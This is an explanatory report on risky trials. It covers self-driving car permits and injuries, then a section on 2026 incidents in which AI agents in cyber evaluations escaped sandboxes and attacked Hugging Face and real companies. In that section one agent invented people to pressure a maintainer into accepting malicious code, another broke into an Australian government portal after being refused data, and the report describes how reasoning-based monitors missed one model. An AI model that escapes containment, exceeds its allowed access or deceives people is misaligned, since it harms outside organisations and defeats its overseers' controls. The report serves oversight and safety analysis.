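- They don't give the hours or miles that the drivers worked. Twelve injuries a year among 200 drivers would be 6 per 100, well above the US private-sector average of about 2.4. Among 5,000 drivers, the rate would be a tenth of that average.
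- Zoox's reports cover only its own employees, as SlashGear points out, so they would miss anyone who works for a contractor.
- Employers generally don't have to record an injury that needs only first aid.
- Some of the incidents happened in Waymo's depots, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, so they say little about driving in traffic.

Crash statistics leave out injuries from hard braking when the car hits nothing. An injury that keeps someone off work for five months isn't minor, even if the car is undamaged. Companies that run road trials should record injuries inside the car separately from crashes, along with the hours driven and the reason the car braked.

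### Permits as stages

California requires a company to get a separate permit for each stage of a road trial. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the new rules, some of which took effect that April.

| Stage | Who supervises | Test miles needed before the next stage |
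|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety driver in the car | 50,000 for a car, 500,000 for a heavy truck |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Another 50,000 or 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Remote staff | No further stage |

For a heavy truck, 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California. Robotaxi companies also need permission from another state agency to carry passengers.

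The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Completing 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that a car's crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the insurance institute's study. Uber's fleet had driven more than ten times that distance on the Tempe loop alone.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Submitting a safety assessment to the federal government is still voluntary, although the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash that the government require and evaluate these assessments.

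The DMV must be satisfied that a system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death before it permits deployment, but the rules don't define that phrase. A fixed limit on deaths would be hard to verify, so some discretion seems unavoidable, but it leaves companies unsure how much evidence is enough.

The rules also require a modified permit, more mileage and more paperwork for seven kinds of change during a trial, including a different level of automation or new days of operation. If problems appear, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or weather conditions without stopping its trial. A regulator that could only revoke permits might hesitate to act on early signs of trouble.

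California used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode. Critics warned that a company could improve its figures by discouraging cautious takeovers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a failure of the driving system instead. This is better for cautious safety drivers, though someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. The DMV will also collect data on hard braking, which may help with the injury problem.

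Arizona has required much less. When Herzberg died, a company testing there with a person in the car needed no application or permit specific to automated driving. For driverless tests, it had to send a written statement that its cars met some basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking this. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, other companies could still test just as Uber had. A 2021 state law kept the system of written statements.

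It is hard to show which approach is safer. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules improve safety, and a single death can't settle the question. Arizona's approach has something in its favour, because Waymo's largest driverless record comes from Phoenix, where the company reported 92 million miles by June 2026. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says California had lost considerable ground in automated trucking to Arizona and Texas.

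### What Cruise left out

Staged permits depend on companies telling the regulator what went wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

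Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and played a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In January 2024 lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it.

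Cruise didn't mention the dragging, which mattered most for deciding whether the trial could continue. Without that detail, this looks like a crash that a human driver caused and that any car might have struggled to avoid. The dragging was evidence of a separate fault, that the car would move off with a person underneath, and every car in the fleet might do the same.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing the danger to the public and saying Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, which in effect sent Cruise back to the first stage. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations throughout the United States and recalled 950 cars. In November 2024 it admitted giving a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis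 the following month.

The dragging also shows that a fallback needs testing as carefully as normal driving. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. A team should test the fallback in the situations likely to trigger it, including just after a collision.

### Do slower trials save lives?

People who want faster trials point to the number of road deaths. The NTSB told the Senate, in its testimony on the Tempe crash, that crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effect of releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, the earlier release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, because the cars spread sooner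 and kept improving.

Waymo's record makes this argument stronger than it was in 2018. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and argues that Waymo could have prevented few of them. If the cars are as safe as they appear, keeping them off the road also results in people being hurt, although nobody can identify the victims.

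Those who want more caution reply that one company's record doesn't prove that the technology in general is safer. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) argues that we don't know whether the cars are safer and doubts that regulators should stand aside. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that the other major operators don't volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't check their safety records.

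The two sides are often talking about different decisions. Delay does a lot of harm when a system is already safer than human drivers and ready to replace many of them. If such cars halved the death rate and drove 1% of US miles, they would prevent about 180 deaths a year at the 2018 rate, so a one-year delay would lead to roughly that many deaths. Uber's software in 2018 was far from that point. Putting a second person in each of its 40 Tempe cars would have cost money and perhaps reduced test miles, but the cars weren't yet preventing any deaths.

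Supporters of faster testing are right that fewer test miles today mean a later launch, and so more deaths in the end, if the extra miles teach engineers something they couldn't learn more safely. But accidents also cause delays. Uber stopped road tests for nine months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Cruise never recovered from its suspension. A second person in the car, or a franker meeting with the regulator, would probably have delayed both companies less.

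California's 50,000-mile requirement hardly delays Waymo, which has a long record and whose fleet drives that far in about three hours. A newcomer with ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day needs 50 days. A slow review of a permit change could delay either company for much longer, and during that time the state learns nothing new about how the company's cars drive.

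## Why did supposedly contained AI tests affect real systems?

In 2026, at least four tests of AI agents affected organisations that had no part in them. As far as anyone knows, nobody was hurt, but in each case the people running the test had misjudged what their agents could reach or what the agents would do there. The danger of testing an AI agent on a made-up computer network is harder to see than the danger of testing a car on a public road, because nothing on the network is real.

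Three of the four were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. These are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluators hide secret text (the flag) on a machine in a fictional network and the agent has to break in and find it.

### Four errors of classification

OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations in sandboxes that should have kept agents off the internet. In July 2026, agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their tests. OpenAI had relied on isolation that failed, an error that falls under the sixth screening question, about safeguards.

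OpenAI had received warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled later trouble didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. OpenAI's technical report says that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Under the rules at Edwards Air Force Base, the June alert would probably have been enough to suspend the test.

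Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a simpler mistake in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and staff at both companies believed this. But a misunderstanding between the companies had left a connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the agents came across real organisations and attacked them. The mistake concerned the second question, what the system can reach, and testing the connection before the first run could have corrected it.

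The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its answer to the first question, what the system can do, was therefore out of date. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

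In the fourth case, an OpenAI team asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. A statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia denied the agent some of the information it requested, and the agent got into non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted* points out that this task, unlike a cyber evaluation, did not invite the agent to hack anything. The team seems to have judged the task by its harmless purpose. But the worst credible outcome depends on what an agent can do and reach, and this agent was skilled enough to break into a government website.

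The three cyber evaluations look high-consequence when rated without safeguards, though they would be ordinary trials if the isolation worked. An agent that can attack computers over the internet might damage one that somebody's life depends on, and, as with Morris's worm, nobody can list those computers beforehand. Anthropic concedes that a test network containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk. If its staff had rated the evaluations without safeguards, they would have seen how much depended on one network setting.

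### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. In August it discovered that its search had missed some runs, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and reports finding no other case of similar or worse severity. The total is therefore four incidents in seven runs.

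AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is 1 run in about 12. Taken at face value, its rate is nearly 2,000 times that of Anthropic's first review. But the two figures measure different things:

- All of AISI's agents had internet access, while many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may have had none. If only 100 of them had an open connection (an invented number), six affected runs would be a rate of 6%.
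- AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, including attempts that failed. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By that standard, AISI's count would probably be much lower.
- AISI tested seven models, and they behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The overall rate depends heavily on how many runs each model got.
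- Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed some. AISI combined automated scanning with reading by experts.

OpenAI's cyber evaluations don't yield a useful rate either. An outside review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents shared discoveries, so their attacks are closer to one large event than to 700 independent ones.

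Cyber evaluations run many thousands of times, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so a small risk per run adds up quickly. If each run independently had a 1 in 23,500 chance of affecting an outside organisation, the cumulative risk would grow as follows.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one affected run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
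| 100,000 | 99% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 141,006 runs, the risk per run would have to be below about 1 in 14 million.

The affected runs weren't fully independent. Four of Anthropic's first six hit the same company because the fictional target happened to share a name with a real website. The same partner had built the exercises in all four incidents. A few setup mistakes therefore accounted for all the affected runs, and they would have kept causing problems for as long as the tests continued.

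This affects which precaution would have worked. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of runs, ten closely watched runs have about a 90% chance of revealing it, so AISI could have learned a lot from a small first stage. (The chance may be lower, because some AISI agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.) Ten typical runs from Anthropic's 141,006 would almost certainly have revealed no problem. An engineer with a list of the test environments and a way to check each connection would have helped Anthropic more than pilot runs.

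### What could anyone repair?

Some of the damage was easy to undo. Other effects were permanent, and a few are still unclear.

| Test | Repairable | Lasting | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations | Agents took passwords and keys, which their owners can replace | Agents copied private code and test data | Whether anyone else copied the test data that agents made public |
| Anthropic's evaluations | An agent published a malicious software package, which the registry removed after about an hour | Agents extracted user data and passwords | Whether one company could restore the records that an agent deleted |
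| AISI's evaluation | Agents left fake accounts and messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code | AISI found no lasting harm | Whether anyone kept the malicious files that agents sent |
| OpenAI's research task | The agent left files on a government server | The agent read non-public files | Whether it affected other government systems |

Most of the lasting effects are disclosures, which nobody can reverse, but they don't seem to have been severe. The Australian portal held grouped statistics rather than individual medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*. Anthropic's worst case involved a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and its severity depends on what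 those rows contained.

None of the four tests was an ordinary experiment, even if every harm turns out to be minor, because outsiders had to deal with some of the damage. Hugging Face had to secure its servers, and an unpaid programmer may have had to work out that a helpful contributor was an AI.

Luck also limited the harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test, and another member of the public opened a suspicious file inside a sealed environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A less careful maintainer could have passed the code on to everyone who used the project.

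### How long did discovery take?

AISI noticed its problem fastest, partly because a general security alarm went off when an agent used a service that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

| Test | From first known effect to discovery | From discovery to warning those affected | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
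| Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| AISI's evaluation | 3 days | Within a week | 7 days |
| OpenAI's research task | 54 days | 30 days | 43 days |

The time in the first row starts from the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

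OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this version raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

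The Australian case is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August but waited until 10 September to email a public mailbox. On 16 September it published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people reported them. The Australian breach wasn't among the six examples, and the public learned of it from Albanese a week later.

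A late warning can turn repairable harm into lasting harm. An organisation can replace a stolen password within minutes of hearing about the theft, but after 84 days it may have deleted the logs that would show what the intruder did.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Evaluators want to know what a model could do if someone misused it. Developers put filters, called classifiers, on their released models to block help with cyberattacks. If a filtered model fails to break into a test machine, evaluators can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. They need to know because criminals may find a way around the filter, and because the developer has to decide how strong to make the filter. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all switched such filters off for their cyber evaluations.

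This makes the model under test more dangerous than the one customers use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testing the finished product would have been much safer but would have revealed less about the model's full ability.

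Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking for a similar reason. In both cases, safety then depended on whatever protection was left. Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

Making tests realistic creates further risks. AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it and agents needed to download tools. Evaluators also fill their fictional networks with lifelike details, so a model can't use a target's realism alone to determine whether it has left the exercise.

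Hard tasks also make such incidents more likely. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat breaking the rules as the only way to solve the task. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. That should remove broken tasks, but evaluators still need tasks too hard for today's models so that they can tell when a better model arrives.

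Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict by removing filters while keeping the network sealed and monitored. A filter distorts the measurement because it changes what a model will do. A sealed network and a live monitor that stops a run only when an agent leaves its permitted area both limit who can get hurt, and they leave most scores much the same.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the ability being tested involves outsiders, such as deceiving a stranger online. Evaluators can simulate the stranger, but the result may not apply to real people. Anthropic built a simulation based on its worst incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a real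 company.

### A faulty set-up or a reckless model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The company had told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude could arguably treat anything it found as part of the exercise.

Six weeks later Anthropic largely changed its mind. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now saw two faults in the models, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

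The evidence comes partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, sometimes changing what the model saw. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that it was not in a simulation was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, an older model, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, but it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the original run, a third model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, and Anthropic praised this in July. The model continued in most restarts, so its original good behaviour may have been luck.

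The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the incidents to an operational problem in the supply of evaluations, rather than to four separate model failures, because one partner built all four exercises. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which seems right.

AISI's case is hard to explain that way, because the test's internet connection was intentional. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises a joint review from October. AISI found that Mythos 5 carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The set-up was similar for all four models, so it can't account for the difference.

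Both explanations are therefore partly true. The operational explanation is the better guide to preventing an incident, because a team can already check a network connection but nobody can yet guarantee a model's judgement. Once a connection is open by mistake, the model's behaviour has more influence on how serious the incident becomes.

Critics of OpenAI put more weight on human decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's governance, argues that employees made safety decisions at every step, including how quickly to resume after fixing only part of the problem. The restart on 7 July supports this. Knowing why the agents misbehaved wouldn't explain why people let the evaluations continue after the June alert.

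Outsiders have had limited opportunities to check these accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note explicitly. The work was originally planned for two days, but according to METR (2026), OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

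That was a real improvement, but the company under investigation still controlled the access. A commenter on the review's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. METR wants companies to log such incidents and allow independent investigations into the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

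### What the laboratories changed

Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff then reviewed each workload and decided which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It was responding both to the breach and to early evidence suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

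The new rules require stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised component doesn't open a path to the internet. They also require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, not 20% of the company's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says OpenAI hasn't revealed how much of its computing it monitors.

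For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the run. This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in June the run continued. But the monitoring system may take up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could have an hour before staff pause the run. Hugging Face's intruders were active for days, so an hour would have been a great improvement. The malicious package in Anthropic's test, however, was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

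Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also fail because, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's actual motives. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The model's own caution and the monitor would both have failed because of the same error, so they weren't independent safeguards. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person.

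Anthropic also paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside organisations until it had new rules for those organisations. By default, evaluators must seal the environment and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They must state which targets are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that may turn out to be false. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

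OpenAI's isolation failed again in September, when a model in training reached the internet. Business Today reports that this time the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

In November OpenAI went further, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it considers training its most advanced models without live internet access to be the responsible approach. Models and safeguards must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research systems can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit doesn't include the time people take to decide, but the automatic stop removes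 this delay when monitoring detects internet access during training.

In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, to cover training as well as release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As of early December, the latest public version appears to be from April 2025 (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The November rules may already cover much of what the revision would, but outsiders can't yet compare them with new thresholds.

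Stricter isolation would not have prevented the Australian breach, because an agent that collects public statistics needs the internet and has good reason to visit a government statistics portal. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its most advanced models with tools, which should cover such tasks. It could also limit what an agent may do on each site, for example by giving it a tool that can only fetch published pages and hands the task back to a person when a site refuses a request.

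## Who should approve a dangerous trial, and must those at risk consent?

When OpenAI's staff resumed their cyber evaluations in July 2026, they didn't need permission from anyone outside the company, and Hugging Face had no say. Medical researchers, by contrast, usually need a board with at least one outside member to approve a study before they try a new treatment on patients, and the patients normally have to agree to take part.

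### Two legal tests of risk

The Common Rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers research on people that US federal agencies carry out, fund or choose to regulate under it. An institutional review board examines each study before it begins. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns aren't scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may give the board information but can't otherwise take part in the review.

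The dividing line between safe and dangerous studies is "minimal risk", which means that the expected harm is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate test for trials of medical devices. A "significant risk device" is one with a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. The definition names implants, life-support equipment and devices that are very important for diagnosing or treating disease, and it also covers any other device with the same potential. Michigan State University tells its review board to consider the proposed use of a device as well as the device itself.

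The sponsor (whoever is responsible for the study) classifies the device first. The review board must then check that classification and change it if it disagrees, unless the FDA has already ruled, according to Northeastern University's *Significant Risk Non significant risk devices* (2024). For devices, the classification determines who must approve the study, according to NIH's *Research Involving Medical Devices* (2025) and eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*.

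| | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Minimal risk: one experienced reviewer can approve a study of a listed kind | More than minimal risk: a majority at a board meeting must approve, and the board normally looks again at least once a year |
| FDA device rules | Nonsignificant risk: the board must approve | Significant risk: the FDA and the board must both approve |

Device studies in either class normally need the patients' informed consent. Under the Common Rule, a board can waive consent for some minimal-risk research, as CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?* explains.

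The FDA's test concerns the potential for serious harm, which is close to the definition of a high-consequence trial, whereas minimal risk combines probability with severity, so a small enough chance of death might count as minimal. The 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 come to about 1 in 9,000 residents over the year, or 1 in 3.3 million per day. If ordinary road travel is the standard, a one-day study with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a volunteer would pass. It is also unclear whose daily life counts. If it is the participants' own, researchers could expose someone who already lives dangerously to more risk and still call it minimal.

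### A surgical robot and a test car

Suppose a hospital wants to test a robot that stitches bowel tissue using learned software. A leaking stitch can kill, and the robot treats disease, so it is a significant risk device. The hospital needs approval from the FDA and the review board, and each patient has to consent.

A robot's class can change with its use. If the surgical robot only watches a surgeon and records where it would have put each stitch, and nobody acts on the recording, the board might reasonably rate it a nonsignificant risk. If the manufacturer ships it only for research on laboratory animals and labels it that way, most of the device rules don't apply. The delivery robot also changed class when its engineers took it out of the hall.

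A self-driving test car isn't a medical device, so the FDA has no role. The Common Rule doesn't normally apply to a company that pays for its own road tests either.

Suppose instead that a university tests the car with a federal grant. The Common Rule applies if the research involves "human subjects", and the safety driver may well be one, for instance if the researchers measure her attention. A pedestrian probably isn't one, but the regulation doesn't mention bystanders, so a board must apply the definition. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or uses identifiable private information. The car's cameras record a man crossing the road, but crossing a road isn't private, and the researchers want to learn about the car.

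On the other hand, the regulation counts changes to a person's environment as an intervention if researchers make them for research purposes, and a test car arguably changes a street. This argument seems convincing when the researchers are studying how pedestrians react to the car, but it is much weaker when they are studying its brakes.

Oddly, a researcher who asks a pedestrian how he felt when a two-tonne vehicle came towards him must find out whether the interview needs review, while the colleague who drove the vehicle may not have to find out whether the test does.

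Even if a board reviews the study because the safety driver is taking part, the approval criteria refer only to risks to subjects. Risks to other people come up later, when researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and by then a pedestrian may already have been killed.

The problem extends beyond cars. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) examines technology research in streets, shops, homes and on social media, where people can become research subjects without knowing it. He finds that this research largely lacks ethical guidelines and independent oversight. But he doesn't think extending the existing rules would be enough, because researchers couldn't respect informed consent or a right to withdraw without severely altering their research.

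### New technology as an experiment on society

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, and that it makes little moral difference whether a company calls this research, selling a product or improving a service. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power, after more than 50 years, is no longer experimental in some respects, but burying its waste still is.

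Van de Poel's argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can still change a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do, but by the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Better forecasting helps only a little, because surprises remain. Van de Poel therefore prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch its effects and adjust it. Since this amounts to an experiment on people, he looks to medical ethics for its limits. He went through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule article by article and adapted their provisions into 16 conditions. Schiaffonati's conditions for robots come from this list. The table applies several of the other conditions to a road trial.

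| Condition | What it could mean for a test car |
|---|---|
| Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible | Low speeds and a few well-lit streets |
| Scale up deliberately | One car, then five, with a review in between |
| Avoid lock-in | The city keeps its buses until the results are in |
| Don't undermine resilience | Ambulances can still get through if the whole fleet stops |
| Make responsibilities clear | Everyone knows who can halt the trial |
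| Inform people and give them influence | The company publishes its routes, and residents can get them changed |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | A council or a public agency decides |
| Protect vulnerable people and spread hazards fairly | No early trials outside schools, and no single district bears all the risk |

Flight-test teams already use gradual scaling and containment, but they can mostly ignore the conditions about approval and fairness because the people at risk are usually their own pilots.

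Two of van de Poel's conditions are weaker than their medical originals. The Nuremberg Code requires experimenters to avoid death and disabling injury. Van de Poel instead requires them to contain risks as far as reasonably possible, because nobody can promise to avoid all such harm when the effects are unknown. The medical codes also require the benefits to outweigh the risks. He requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because people lack the knowledge to weigh the two. Both changes are understandable, but they give experimenters a lot of leeway. Uncertainty about some effects is a poor reason not to weigh the obvious ones. Uber couldn't have quantified the risk in Tempe, but it knew that its car could kill a pedestrian.

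### A pedestrian who cannot opt out

New Humanist quotes the bioethicist Hank Greely's two rules for research, which are not to do things to people without their consent and not to accept a crazy ratio of risk to benefit. A nurse might have no sensible way to walk to work except along a street where a company tests its cars, even though she doesn't own a car and has never heard of the trial. If the first rule applies to her, the company needs her permission.

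The company would also need consent from everyone else who uses the test streets. If there are 20,000 of them and each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. Van de Poel raises this difficulty when he objects that individual consent would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The company couldn't even list the people to ask, because visitors come and go. A surgeon has neither problem, because the surgeon knows which patient to ask, and a patient who refuses doesn't stop anyone else's operation.

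The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested a substitute for individual consent. The experimenters would share the relevant information widely, and a group of people with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk would consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel asks whether this group must be unanimous. If so, any one member can again veto the trial. If a majority is enough, other people may consent for the nurse, which is hardly consent. He adds that the information a rational person would want may not exist yet.

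Warning signs are easier to arrange. They would let the nurse cross more carefully, and some people could choose another street. But a sign gives her a choice only if she can easily avoid the cars, and once the trial covers the whole city, she can withdraw only by staying indoors.

Consent works better for some trials of software. Someone owns each computer, so a team can ask the owner before letting an agent attack it, as professional security testers routinely do. AISI could have recruited maintainers who agreed to receive suspicious code at an unannounced time. The trial would have been slightly less realistic, but the institute would not have had to rely on anyone outside it to be vigilant.

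### What could stand in for consent

Van de Poel's main substitute for the nurse's consent is approval by a democratically legitimate body. She can vote for the council, complain to it and try to replace it. These powers are weaker than a right to refuse, and a majority may be willing to put a minority at risk. He relies on his other conditions to prevent that, including people's influence over the trial and special protection for vulnerable groups.

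One of these safeguards is a fair spread of risks and benefits. If a company tests in a poor district but plans to sell rides in a rich one, the poor district's residents bear the risk of a service meant for others. Moving some of the early trials to the rich district would be fairer, though it wouldn't make the trials any safer. Spreading the risk also has a limit, because a first trial is better held on an empty industrial estate than outside schools, even if the schools are chosen fairly.

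Compensation matters because the nurse gets nothing from the trial. A company could set aside money beforehand so that an injured person doesn't have to spend years proving negligence. But a promise to pay isn't permission, just as most people would object to a stranger breaking their leg even if the stranger paid them generously.

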